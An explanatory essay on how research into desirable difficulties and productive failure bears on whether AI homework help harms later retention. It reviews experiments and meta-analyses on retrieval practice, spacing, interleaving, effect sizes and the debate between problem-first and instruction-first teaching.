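# Do desirable difficulties and productive failure predict when AI help harms or improves retention?

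## How can someone complete a task and learn little from it?

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. Performance is how well someone does during practice, or while help is available. Learning is a lasting change in what someone can do, and it shows later, when the help is gone. This decades-old distinction matters more now that an AI chatbot can finish much of the school and office work that a person set out to learn from. Two lines of research on human learning are relevant here. Research on desirable difficulties has found that some conditions that slow people down during practice help them remember more later. Research on productive failure has found that struggling with a problem before a lesson can help people learn more deeply from the lesson.

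A student could paste each of twelve homework problems on quadratic equations into a chatbot, read the solution, copy it out and hand in twelve correct answers. A week later, in class and without a phone or laptop, the same student might solve only one of four similar equations, a result the teacher could not have predicted from the homework mark.

The case is invented, but teachers saw similar ones before chatbots existed. Elizabeth Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, recalls in Bjork and Bjork (2011) that she became interested in the subject when students came to her office to lament that they had done badly on an exam after studying hard. Unlike the student with the chatbot, they had put in the effort, but in both cases the work seemed to be going well at the time.

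### Why practice scores mislead

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) give the fullest account of the distinction in *Learning Versus Performance*, a review of experiments on movement skills and verbal material. They count as learning only changes that last and carry over to new situations. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice or straight after it, and some of it may be gone by the following week. Practice scores can hide learning that has happened or suggest learning that has not.

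Researchers found hidden learning first, in rats. In 1930 the psychologists Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that found food at the end each time made fewer and fewer errors. Another group found no food until day 11, and until then they made as many errors as rats that never found food. After the food appeared, their errors dropped almost immediately to the level of the rats that had found food from the start. They had been learning the maze all along without showing it.

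Krueger's 1929 experiment is closer to a classroom. People studied lists of words until they could recall every word. One group then stopped, while the other did the same number of trials again. The extra trials could not raise a perfect score, so a teacher looking only at that day's scores would have judged the groups equal. But the group that kept studying recalled more on tests up to 28 days later.

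The opposite error matters more for the student with the chatbot, and the nearest precedent in the review is research on physical guidance. In 1968 Baker had people practise following a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements and the rest alone. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group retained no more than people who had only watched. Similarly, cricketers who trained in a harness that corrected their bowling improved their technique in the short term but gained no lasting advantage over bowlers who trained without one.

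Part of a guided learner's score is due to the guidance. In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, Bjork and Bjork (2023) explain more generally that learners often recall knowledge easily during practice because the setting keeps supplying cues that are likely to be missing at the exam. A chatbot's full solution, open on the screen while the student writes, is about as strong a cue as a practice setting can provide.

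It is hard for learners to notice that they have learned little. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 2004 study by Koriat and colleagues in which people studied pairs of words and predicted how likely they were to remember each pair. Some predicted their recall on an immediate test, others on a test a day or a week later. The predictions were the same, although recall fell steeply with the delay. People seem to judge by how easily something comes to mind now and assume that it will stay that way. The student in the example might well have sincerely told the teacher that they had learned the material from the homework.

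Practice scores still have some value. Soderstrom and Bjork set out to show that performance and learning can differ, and they chose studies that show it, so a teacher can't use their review to estimate how often a good homework mark overstates what a student has learned. The guidance experiments also tested movements of the arm and body, so applying their results to algebra requires further argument. But they do establish that help can raise a score throughout practice without leaving the learner any better off at the end.

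### What to measure, and when

Tests can measure two aspects of learning, retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying them across a range of situations, including ones that do not match the training. For example, a student who has practised only bare quadratic equations shows retention by solving the same sort a week later, and transfer by working out when a thrown ball will hit the ground.

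Measuring either one requires an unaided test, meaning one taken without AI or other outside help. The research literature has been careless about this. *The Wrong Test* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026) points to a review by Deng and colleagues of experiments with ChatGPT. Of the 51 studies used in the review's estimate of academic performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment itself, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly ruled it out. An average across such studies may largely reflect how well ChatGPT writes.

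Measuring retention also requires a delayed test, an unaided test given days or weeks after study. Suppose the student had tried the four equations without the chatbot on the evening of the homework. Failing that evening would mean the student had never learned the method, while succeeding then but failing a week later would mean the student had learned it and then forgotten it. Strictly speaking, only the second case is a failure of retention, and a delayed test alone cannot distinguish it from the first. Soderstrom and Bjork therefore advise experimenters to test both soon after practice and after a delay. Recalling something strengthens the memory of it, so an early test can change the result of the later one, but experimenters can avoid this by testing different people at each point.

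One student forgetting work done with AI help is little evidence that the help was to blame, because many people who do their homework alone have also forgotten it a week later. It is more useful to compare a group that had AI help with a similar group that did not.

### How big is a difference of 0.2?

Studies of this kind usually report the gap between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. The resulting number often goes by the name of Cohen's d. Say two groups of students sit the same unaided test, marked out of 100, and that scores within each group have an SD of 15 points. The group that practised alone averages 65 and the group that practised with a chatbot averages 62. Then

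d = (65 − 62) / 15 = 0.2

in favour of practising alone. The two groups still overlap almost entirely. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about 58% of the students who practised alone score above the chatbot group's average, where 50% would mean no difference at all. Or pick one student at random from each group: the one from the higher group comes out ahead 55.6% of the time, according to Graph Paper Diaries' *Visualizing Effect Sizes* (2019). A difference of 0.2 therefore says very little about any one student.

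Whether a difference of 0.2 SD is small depends on what it is compared with. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the Center for Global Development, a research institute, points out that the studies he worked from were not about education. Programmes tested in real schools rarely change test scores by much. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies* (2020) reports a median effect on learning of 0.10 SD in randomised trials. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects in randomised education trials with standardised tests are below 0.05 SD. Compared with these results, 0.2 is large, as Kraft (2020) had already argued in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*. If a form of AI help lowered scores by 0.2 SD across a school system, the loss would be twice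 the gain from the median programme.

The yardstick fits large field trials best. Small studies tend to produce larger and more erratic effects, so a d of 0.2 from an afternoon in a laboratory, on a test of the exact material people had just studied, is less impressive than the same d from a year in schools. A percentage drop can't be converted into d without the SD. The 3-point gap in the example is a drop of a little under 5% whatever the SD is, but d would be 0.5 if the SD were 6 points.

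### Two theories about difficulty

In *Memory and Metamemory Considerations in the Training of Human Beings*, Robert Bjork (1994) introduced the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that makes practice harder but improves later retention or transfer. Examples include spreading study over several days and retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory to learn it. Bjork and Bjork have sometimes regretted the name because it led some teachers to think that any difficulty helps learning. Many difficulties only hinder it, and even a well-chosen one does so when the learner lacks the background to cope with it.

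Productive failure is a teaching design that the learning scientist Manu Kapur proposed in 2008. Learners try to solve a new kind of problem, usually fail, and only then are taught the solution. In one of Kapur's tasks, 14- and 15-year-olds try to invent a formula for how consistently a footballer scores before their teacher shows them the standard deviation. In *Productive Failure*, Kapur and Roll (2023) use "failure" to mean only that students do not find the standard solution by themselves. Struggling without the later instruction does not count as productive failure.

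Desirable difficulties concern how to arrange practice, while productive failure concerns whether problem solving comes before teaching. A student who learned the quadratic formula on Monday and tries to recall it on Thursday faces a desirable difficulty. That student can no longer use productive failure to learn quadratics, because the teaching has already happened.

Bjork and Kapur also differ on whether learners need to succeed. Bjork (2013) writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that asking learners to produce an answer helps only if they have the knowledge and cues to succeed, whereas Kapur designs problems he expects students not to solve. Their views partly overlap, since Bjork and Bjork have since allowed that recalling relevant parts of the knowledge can be enough, and Kapur and Roll want problems on which students can make real progress without finishing. Still,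 someone designing an AI tutor might follow Bjork and give a stuck student enough of a cue to succeed, or follow Kapur and hold back help, then teach afterwards.

### Two kinds of AI help

AI help comes in two broad kinds. Answer-giving help supplies the solution or the finished work. Guided help gives hints, questions or explanations and leaves the solution to the learner. Had the student with the quadratics asked which method suited the first problem, and then used it, that would have been guided help. (The word has an awkward history here. The physical guidance in the joystick experiment carried people through the movement, which puts it much closer to answer-giving.)

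How much a student learns with a tool depends as much on how they use it as on the tool itself. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) separates general-purpose chatbots from tools built for education and presents the second as more promising. But a student can ask an ordinary chatbot for only a hint. Even a full solution can help if the student studies it as a worked example, a problem shown with its solution, which teachers have long used. A student who just copies the solution misses that benefit, even though both students would hand in the same page.

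Cardoso-Silva, who teaches data science at the London School of Economics, would bet that cognitive psychologists were not surprised by the recent experiments in which students gained little from chatbots. That may be right, but it is a judgement made after the results were known. Such judgements are easy to make because whether a difficulty counts as "desirable" depends on its outcome. If people remember less after using AI, one can say that the help removed a desirable difficulty, and if they remember more, that it removed an undesirable one. To predict retention from research on desirable difficulties and productive failure, researchers have to identify, before the delayed test, which mental work a given kind of AI help takes over, which it leaves to the learner, and which of these matters for memory.

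## Which difficulties improve retention, and why?

Four difficulties have the best record of improving retention. Learners can recall material they have already studied, generate an answer themselves, space their practice over several sessions, or interleave it, which means mixing different kinds of problem in one session. Each replaces something easier that students commonly do. Researchers have published meta-analyses of all four, which average the results of many experiments.

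### Recalling and rereading

Studies of retrieval practice usually compare it with rereading, which is easier. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) compared the two with 120 undergraduates and two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read one passage for seven minutes and then reread it for another seven. They read the other passage for seven minutes and then spent seven minutes writing down all they could remember, without looking back at it. They recalled about 70% of it on average, so they reviewed less of the material than when they reread.

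A third of the students took a final test five minutes later, a third after two days and a third after a week. They recalled these shares of each passage:

| | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Read once, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |

Rereading led recall by 0.52 SD after five minutes, but recall led by 0.95 SD after two days and 0.83 SD after a week. A teacher who tested the class at the end of the lesson would therefore have chosen the method that produced worse retention.

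A second experiment, with 180 students, showed a sharper contrast. One group read a passage for four periods, an average of 14 times. Another read it for one period, three or four times, and then recalled it three times. The group that only read remembered more after five minutes (83% versus 71%) but less after a week (40% versus 61%). *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* (2024) describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wheeler and colleagues, in which people who kept restudying a list of 40 words did better after five minutes, and people who kept recalling it did better after a week.

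The most recognisable mark of a desirable difficulty is that learners do better with the easier method during practice or just after it, but better with the harder method on a delayed test. An experiment with a single test cannot show this reversal.

Rowland (2014) pooled 159 comparisons of testing with restudy and found an average advantage for testing of 0.50 in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The advantage was 0.69 when the final test came at least a day later and 0.41 when it came sooner. So testing usually helps more than restudy on early tests too, and many experiments show no reversal from an early advantage for restudy to a later one for testing. Unpublished studies found a smaller benefit than published ones, 0.25 against 0.58. This may be less a sign of publication bias than a result of the unpublished studies' tendency to use harder initial tests without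 feedback, because the gap nearly disappeared among studies where learners either got feedback or recalled most of the material. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* (2025) also reports an average of 0.50 in classrooms.

### Generating, spacing and interleaving

Generation means producing something instead of reading it. In a typical experiment, some people see "WINTER – SNOW" and others see "WINTER – S _ _ _" and have to supply the word. Unlike retrieval practice, which draws on a particular earlier study session, generation can draw on anything the person knows. *The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) reports an average benefit of 0.40 SD across 86 studies. Most of those used single words or similarly simple material, but *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) reports almost the same average, 0.41, for whole texts in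 which readers had to fill in missing letters or put scrambled sentences in order. The extra time these tasks took did not account for the benefit. Bjork and Bjork (2011) argue in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* that students who look up an answer they could have produced themselves give up "a powerful learning opportunity".

Spacing means dividing study time between sessions instead of massing the same total time into one, which is easier. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, averaged 271 comparisons and found that people recalled 47.3% of what they had spaced and 36.7% of what they had massed. Only 12 of the comparisons showed no benefit or a loss. Spacing led by nine percentage points even on tests within a minute of study, so here too the easier method had no early advantage on average. The lead grew to 29 points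 on tests after 8 to 30 days, though that figure comes from only six comparisons.

Most of that research used lists of words or word pairs. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, looked only at students learning course material in real classes, with at least a day between sessions, and still found a benefit of 0.54 SD. The best gap between sessions depends on how long the learner needs to remember the material. Mawson and Kang cite research suggesting a gap of 10–20% of that time, or three to six days for an exam 30 days away.

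Interleaving mixes topics instead of covering them one at a time (blocking), as textbooks normally do. In a 2007 experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, described by Bjork and Bjork, people learned to calculate the volumes of several kinds of solid. A week later, those who had practised the kinds mixed together solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised them in blocks. The benefit is usually much smaller. Across 59 studies, Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, found an average effect size of 0.42 in favour of interleaving, with 0.67 for learning to recognise painters' styles and only 0.34 for mathematics. For words, the effect was −0.39, meaning that blocking worked better.

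Brunmair and Richter argue that interleaving helps people see how categories differ because it puts examples of them side by side, while blocking makes it easier to see what the members of one category share. Interleaving therefore helps most when the categories are easy to confuse. In blocked practice, a student solving twelve quadratic equations in a row never has to work out which method a problem needs. But blocking did better when people had to learn French pronunciation rules from examples, which requires spotting what a set of words has in common.

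### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation in 1992 and restated it in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (2020). In their account, every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well someone has learned something, meaning how closely it connects with other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can recall it now, given the cues they have. A hotel room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but very little storage strength. A childhood phone number may be hard to recall despite having high storage strength.

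Performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength, which fades. Bjork and Bjork assume that storage strength, once built up, is never lost, so forgetting is a loss of access to a memory that still exists. High storage strength slows that loss and makes relearning faster.

In this theory, studying something or recalling it raises both its storage strength and its retrieval strength, and recalling it raises them more. The higher the storage strength already is, the more retrieval strength the learner gains, but the higher the retrieval strength already is, the less storage strength the learner gains.

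Suppose a student learns the quadratic formula on Monday. Recalling it five minutes later is easy, so it adds almost no storage strength. By Thursday the student has half forgotten the formula, and recalling it successfully takes some effort but adds much more storage strength. If the student waits until the formula is completely forgotten, there is no successful recall to strengthen the memory. On this account, the best time to practise is when recall is hard but will still succeed.

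The same reasoning applies to the other difficulties. A gap between sessions lets retrieval strength fall before the next one. Interleaving does this on a smaller scale, because a student who switches from sphere problems to cone problems and back has to recall the method for spheres again. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, rereading a passage left all of it easy to recall for a few minutes but added little storage strength. After two days, students therefore remembered less of the passage they had reread than of the one they had practised recalling.

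A weakness of the theory is that nobody can observe storage strength directly. Bjork and Bjork accept that it shows only in how slowly people forget or how quickly they relearn, so explaining good retention by high storage strength comes close to restating the result. As they state it, the theory also predicts the direction of effects but not their size, so a teacher can't use it to work out how much forgetting is enough. It does predict that more demanding recall should help more, provided it succeeds, and Rowland's figures support this. Among studies with feedback or high initial scores, the benefit was 0.81 for practice tests that made people recall the material without cues and 0.36 for tests that only asked them to recognise it.

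### Is it the difficulty or the match with the test?

According to a rival account, transfer-appropriate processing, people remember best when practice requires the same mental operations as the test. This explanation doesn't depend on difficulty. Students who practise recalling a passage do well at recalling it because they have practised the same task. Roediger and Karpicke thought their results fitted both this account and Bjork's.

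Some experiments strongly support this account. In a 2009 experiment by Johnson and Mayer, people watched a presentation about lightning and then practised either explaining how lightning works or answering questions that required them to apply the explanation. A week later, each group did better on the kind of test it had practised. But across the literature, Rowland found that the benefit was no larger when the practice and final tests had the same format (0.46) than when their formats differed (0.58). The account also doesn't easily explain why rereading was ahead after five minutes, since recall practice matches a recall test just as well then as after a week.

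Kornell, Bjork and Garcia offered a simpler explanation of the reversal in 2011. If one student rereads ten facts, the memory of each becomes slightly stronger. If another student tries to recall the ten without feedback and remembers seven, the memory of those seven becomes much stronger and the other three don't change. Five minutes later, a slight gain in strength is enough to recall a fact, so the rereader scores ten and the other student seven. A week later that is no longer enough, so the rereader may have forgotten most of the ten while the other student still remembers the seven.

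If this is right, showing learners the answers after they try to recall them should remove the early disadvantage, because it also strengthens the three facts they missed. Rowland's data fit this: in the studies with feedback or high initial scores, testing was already ahead by 0.58 on tests within a day, and by 0.78 on later ones. So a reversal is good evidence that a difficulty was desirable, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, since feedback may have removed the reversal and kept the benefit.

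### When recall fails and when material is complex

Retrieval practice has almost no benefit over rereading when learners recall half the material or less and get no feedback. Rowland found an average effect size of 0.03 in such studies. Without feedback, the effect rose to 0.29 when learners recalled between half and three quarters of the material, and to 0.56 when they recalled more. In studies with feedback, it was 0.73.

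However, failed attempts can still improve learning. Bjork and Bjork cite experiments in which people took tests they were bound to fail and then learned more from studying the answers. *Learning from mistakes* (2026) tests the idea that the errors themselves cause the benefit. In its first experiment, with 29 people, testing beat restudy by 0.57 SD, and the size of people's errors helped predict the effect. Here the attempt helps because of the correction that follows, which is a different mechanism from strengthening a memory by successfully recalling it.

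It is less clear how far the findings extend to complex material. A learner who is already struggling to hold the parts of a problem in mind may have no working memory left for an added difficulty, a concern known as cognitive load. Rowland found about the same benefit for prose (0.58) as for word pairs (0.59), but remembering a passage is much less complex than solving equations. For mathematics, Murray, Horner and Göbel (2025), in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, estimated the benefit of spacing at 0.28, about half of what Mawson and Kang found across classroom subjects.

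Other results suggest that complexity doesn't always cancel the benefit. Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving helped more with more complex material. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* acknowledges some early evidence against retrieval practice for complex topics but concludes that it does help with them, including physiology, and reports an average effect of 0.40 for transfer. The benefit probably depends heavily on what the learner already knows, so the same exercise could help one student in a class and be too hard for another.

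### A typeface that was meant to help

According to a framework that Schindler and Richter draw on, a difficulty must also add mental work that matters for the later test and that the material doesn't already prompt. A story's familiar order already leads readers to connect its events, so filling in missing letters may help by drawing their attention to details. A textbook passage already draws attention to its details, so readers may gain more from putting its sentences in order. Individual experiments testing this framework have given inconsistent results, but the pooled data favour it.

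Sans Forgetica is a typeface with slanted letters and gaps in them. Its developers intended the gaps as a desirable difficulty that would help readers remember words by making them fill in the missing parts. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues had reported that awkward typefaces improved memory both in the laboratory and in high-school classes. But *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (2025) lists six studies that found no benefit of Sans Forgetica over ordinary type, and *Influence of letter shape on readers' emotional experience* (2023) notes that some studies have found a disadvantage.

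There are exceptions. Cui and Liu (2022), in *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, found that people recognised words better after studying them in Sans Forgetica than in Arial. *Distinctive Sans Forgetica font does not benefit memory accuracy* (2022) found no benefit in its own experiments, but mentions one study in which only very good readers and spellers gained and another in which people gained only if they were not expecting a test. Students revising for an exam are expecting a test, so these results do little to support using the typeface as a study aid.

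*Distinctive Sans Forgetica font* leaves open whether the typeface is too easy to have an effect or difficult in the wrong way. Comparison with generation experiments suggests the second. Someone who sees "WINTER – S _ _ _" has to think about winter to find the word, whereas someone who sees "snow" in broken letters can make it out without thinking about what snow is or how it relates to anything else. The reading is slower, but the extra effort goes into recognizing the word, which the exam won't test.

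### Why learners prefer the easier method

Learners can feel retrieval strength but not storage strength, and they tend to mistake the first for the second. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, students rated how well they would remember the passage in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had only read it averaged 4.8, and those who had recalled it three times averaged 4.0. The students who had only read it were the most confident group, but they remembered the least a week later.

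People can misjudge which way of studying helped them more, even after taking a test. In 2008 Kornell and Bjork showed people six landscapes by each of 12 artists, with the artist's name below each picture. For half the artists, the six paintings appeared in a row (blocking), and for the other half they were mixed with other artists' work (interleaving). When people then had to identify who had painted new pictures, they did better with the artists whose work they had seen interleaved. Yet when asked after the test which arrangement had helped them more, most chose blocking. Seeing six similar paintings in a row probably made each style seem obvious.

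The preference for rereading is sometimes reasonable. Rereading did produce better results after five minutes, and a student who needs to pass a quiz at the end of the lesson and never use the material again could sensibly choose it. Cramming has also helped students pass exams before, so it is hard to talk them out of it. Bjork and Bjork admit that they once thought, "somewhat naively", that showing people the benefits of desirable difficulties would be enough to change how they study. The difficulties slow students down and cause more mistakes straight away, while the benefits arrive weeks later, when few students can tell which way of studying produced them.

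## When does struggling before instruction help?

Productive failure begins before any teaching, unlike recall, spacing and interleaving. Kapur has tested it in Singapore with four lessons on standard deviation, built around a problem about which footballer is the most consistent.

### Inventing a measure of consistency

*Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes lessons in which students spend the first two 50-minute periods working in groups of three on a problem about three strikers whom a football club might hire. They see how many goals each player scored in each of 20 seasons and have to invent a formula that shows who is the most consistent, with no hints about the mathematics.

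By design, every striker in the problem averages 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so the obvious measures, the mean and the range, don't separate them. Students then draw graphs, count the seasons in which a player scored exactly his average, or add up the changes from one season to the next. A group typically produces about six solutions, but in Kapur's study no group found the standard deviation.

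The season-to-season method gives an average change of 2.8 goals for Dave Backhand, 4.4 for Mike Arwen and 4.8 for Ivan Right, which makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right. But Arwen's better and worse seasons happen to alternate, and his figure could be much lower if the same seasons came in a different order. This error is useful because it shows why a measure of consistency should ignore order. The standard deviation does so by measuring how far each season's goals are from the player's own mean. It is 2.4 for Backhand, 2.6 for Arwen and 3.4 for Right, so Arwen is nearly as consistent as Backhand.

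In the third period, the teacher compares the students' solutions with each other and then works through the correct one. By then, students who added up season-to-season changes have a reason to care why the formula measures distance from a fixed point. In the fourth period, the students work on three practice problems, which the teacher discusses with them.

The comparison classes had the same teacher and the same number of periods, but the teacher began by explaining the standard deviation with worked examples. These students got the striker problem in the third period and solved it with the formula they had learned.

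### Results for procedure, concepts and transfer

Kapur tested 133 students the day after the lessons. The two groups were about equally good at calculating a standard deviation. Those who had struggled first were better at explaining why the formula has the form it does and at repairing flawed alternatives. They also did better on a transfer problem that neither group had learned to solve. Students had to decide whether the year's top physics student or top chemistry student deserved a prize, given the winning scores of earlier years in each subject.

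Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, report a smaller study of the same kind, with 74 boys in two classes. On procedure, the class that struggled first averaged 8.70 out of 10 and the class taught first averaged 8.69. The class that struggled first did better on comparing sets of data (7.39 against 5.97) and on concepts (6.12 against 3.01). The gap on concepts is about 1.4 SD, which is very large for an educational experiment, even though the class taught first had solved more problems and done homework.

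Each group was a single class, so some of that gap could come from differences between the classes. The test may also have favoured the class that struggled first. Its concept questions asked students to judge flawed measures of spread, including one that depended on the order of the data, and that class had spent a period discussing flawed measures. As in the recall experiments, part of the result may be due to the match between practice and test.

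Two further experiments in the paper partly answer this. In one, a class studied and ranked seven typical student solutions instead of inventing its own. It scored lower than a productive failure class on concepts (3.44 against 4.77) and on transfer to a similar problem (5.08 against 7.50). In the other, the teacher of the comparison class explained ten important features of the standard deviation, such as why the distances must be positive. The productive failure class still did better on concepts, but not on anything else. Kapur reports later finding advantages on both concepts and transfer when he assigned students to groups at random.

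None of this is strong evidence about retention, because a test on the day after the lessons comes too early to show it.

### Why failing first might help

*Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) describes three proposed mechanisms. Trying a problem activates learners' relevant knowledge, such as what they know about means and graphs in the striker problem. It also makes them aware of what they don't know, and it directs their attention to the features that matter, so that they recognise those features when the teacher explains the solution.

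Kapur's main evidence for the first of these is that students who generated more solutions learned more. This correlation might arise because abler students do both. However, when Kapur and Bielaczyc compared schools with high, medium and low mathematics results, students differed less in how many solutions they could generate than in mathematical ability.

Hints during the attempts don't necessarily prepare students better for the teaching that follows. In one of Kapur's studies, with 109 students in three classes, the class that got hints and prompts from the teacher did worse on the test than the class that got none. Loibl and Rummel found in a similar experiment that guidance improved students' solutions but not what they learned. Across 118 comparisons, *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) reports a difference of only 0.08 SD between attempts with and without such support, which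 was not statistically significant. Hints may add little because a teacher can build on a poor solution just as well as on a good one.

In Kapur (2016), *Examining Productive Failure, Productive Success, Unproductive Failure, and Unproductive Success in Learning*, failure is one of four cases, which depend on how well people do at first and how much they learn in the end:

| | More learning later | Little learning later |
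|---|---|---|
| **Good performance at first** | Productive success: solving problems with support that the teacher gradually removes | Unproductive success: memorising a procedure without understanding it |
| **Poor performance at first** | Productive failure: trying a new problem, then being taught | Unproductive failure: trying to discover a concept with no teaching at all |

Kapur's example of unproductive success is a child who had learned the dictionary definition of "correlate" but misused the word in a sentence: "Me and my parents correlate, because without them I wouldn't be here."

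Like "desirable", these labels describe outcomes. But while students are still giving wrong answers, a teacher can know whether a lesson will follow and whether it will use those answers.

### The average effect

In 2021, Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons between lessons that began with problem solving and lessons that began with teaching, covering more than 12,000 participants. Kapur and Roll report that students who started with a problem scored 0.36 SD higher on concepts and transfer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The two groups scored practically the same on procedures (−0.03).

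The benefit varied with age. For pupils in grades 2 to 5, roughly 7 to 11 years old, teaching first worked slightly better. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students are better at solving problems and judging their own solutions, but they also note that studies with younger children tended to follow the design less closely.

The benefit of struggling first also varied with the subject. About three quarters of the comparisons came from mathematics and physics, so there is little evidence about history or languages. For general skills, such as designing a fair experiment, teaching first did better, possibly because learners can't always tell when they have failed. A student can see that a formula is wrong if it ranks football strikers absurdly, but a child who changes two things at once in an experiment still gets a result and may be satisfied with it.

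Sinha and Kapur also scored how faithfully each study followed the productive failure design, for example whether students produced several solutions and whether the teaching built on them. The benefit was larger in more faithful studies, up to 0.58 SD. Kapur and Roll say this is about three times the effect of a good teacher over a year. That comparison is generous because studies of teachers usually use broad tests of a year's work, not a test of one concept taught that week.

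A bigger problem with the fidelity result is that studies that randomly assigned students to groups met only 32% of the design criteria on average, compared with 77% for studies that compared existing classes. In the studies of existing classes, the groups often differed in more than the order of the lesson, such as in their teacher or the prompts they received. Sinha and Kapur found no sign that the type of study changed the effect of fidelity. Even so, much of the evidence for the full design comes from the studies in which it is hardest to tell whether the order of teaching made the difference.

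### The case for teaching first

The main opposition comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can hold only a few new things in working memory at once. Learners who don't know how to solve a problem have to search for a solution, by trial and error or by looking for steps that bring them closer to the goal. The search takes up working memory they need for learning the method. Sweller has asked "what can conceivably be gained" by leaving learners to search when searching is slow and they may not find a solution.

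Cognitive load theorists recommend giving beginners worked examples instead of having them struggle first. To show a beginner how to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a teacher might write that −2 and −3 multiply to 6 and add to −5, so the equation becomes (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 and x must be 2 or 3. The beginner can concentrate on why each step follows from the last. Someone who has to work out the steps alone might spend ten minutes substituting numbers for x, find 2 and 3, and still not know how to solve the next equation.

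Worked examples lose their advantage as learners improve and can eventually make them learn less, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. A student who can already factorise learns nothing new from the written steps but still has to read them and match them to a method they know, so they learn more by solving the equation themselves. The theory therefore recommends examples for beginners and problems for more advanced learners.

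Several experiments support teaching first. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2020, described by He and colleagues) taught fifth-graders about the energy efficiency of lights and varied only whether teaching came before or after problem solving. With simpler material, the children taught first did better on problems like those in the lesson and as well as the others on transfer problems. With more complex material, they did better on both. The researchers defined complexity as element interactivity, the number of parts a learner has to consider together. By this definition, even a long list of foreign words is simple because a learner can study each word separately, while an equation is more complex because its parts make sense only together.

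Fyfe et al. (2014) taught 122 second- and third-graders what the equals sign means, either before or after the children tried difficult problems with feedback. Teaching first led to better procedural knowledge and a better grasp of how equations are structured. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, also found that teaching first was better for procedures, and that delaying instruction did not by itself improve understanding.

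### Each side's reply

Kapur agrees that people learn little from unguided problem solving alone. But he objects that many of the experiments cited against it left one group to struggle and never taught them. Those experiments show that teaching is better than no teaching, but not that teaching has to come first.

He also discusses a well-known 2004 experiment by Klahr and Nigam, in which children who were taught how to design a fair experiment did better than children left to discover it themselves. He points out that all the children had first tried to design experiments as a baseline test, and most had failed. The successful group had therefore struggled before being taught, much as in productive failure.

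Kapur also argues that cognitive load theorists misjudge what beginners know. In their own theory, existing knowledge reduces the load on working memory. Students who have never heard of the standard deviation still know about averages and graphs, and they know that some footballers are less consistent than others. A well-designed problem lets them use that knowledge. This seems right for the striker problem, but it's less convincing for topics where people have no useful intuitions.

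The best reply from supporters of explicit instruction first is about method. Chen and Kalyuga have criticised studies in which the two groups had different materials or different teachers, a problem Ashman and colleagues avoided by changing only the order. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2019) also suggests that the better order may depend on factors such as element interactivity. Supporters of productive failure can answer that an experiment like Ashman's removes the discussion of students' own solutions, which is what makes the failure productive. Both points are reasonable, but they make the dispute hard to settle, because the strictest experiments test a weaker version of the design than the looser ones do.

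### Does prior knowledge decide it?

He and colleagues tested cognitive load theory against productive failure on a topic in biochemistry, the weak attractions between chemical groups that help give a protein its shape. They randomly assigned students either to watch about 26 minutes of teaching videos and then try a problem, or to do the same in reverse order. Cognitive load theory predicted that teaching first would help beginners most, while productive failure predicted that the problem should come first for everyone.

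Among 367 introductory biology students, who knew less about the topic, those who tried the problem before watching the videos averaged 0.93 out of 16 on it, against 2.72 for those who watched the videos first. But they then did better on the quizzes in the videos and on a final test of similar problems, where they averaged 6.34 out of 24 against 5.07. Among 138 biochemistry students, who knew more, those who watched the videos first did better on the quizzes and averaged 10.72 on the final test, against 9.47 for those who tried the problem first. The order made no significant difference on less similar problems in either course.

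So neither theory predicted both results. He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students still lacked a method for these problems and so needed teaching first, as cognitive load theory says beginners do. But the biology students had even less of a method, and they did better when they tried the problems first. Timing may have raised the problem-first group's scores in biology, because they had watched the videos one or two days before the final test, while the others had watched them four days before. The biochemistry students had a similar schedule, though, and among them the group taught first did better.

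In *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, Zhang and Sweller (2024) found that teaching first worked better for novices than for more advanced learners, as cognitive load theory predicts, but they had only 47 participants. On present evidence, how much a learner knows is not enough to determine the better order, and the goal of the lesson is a better guide. Struggling first has a fair record when older students are learning a mathematical or scientific concept, can make a real attempt at it and then get teaching that uses their attempts. It offers no clear advantage for fluency in a procedure, and young children or people facing very complex material may do better with an explanation first.

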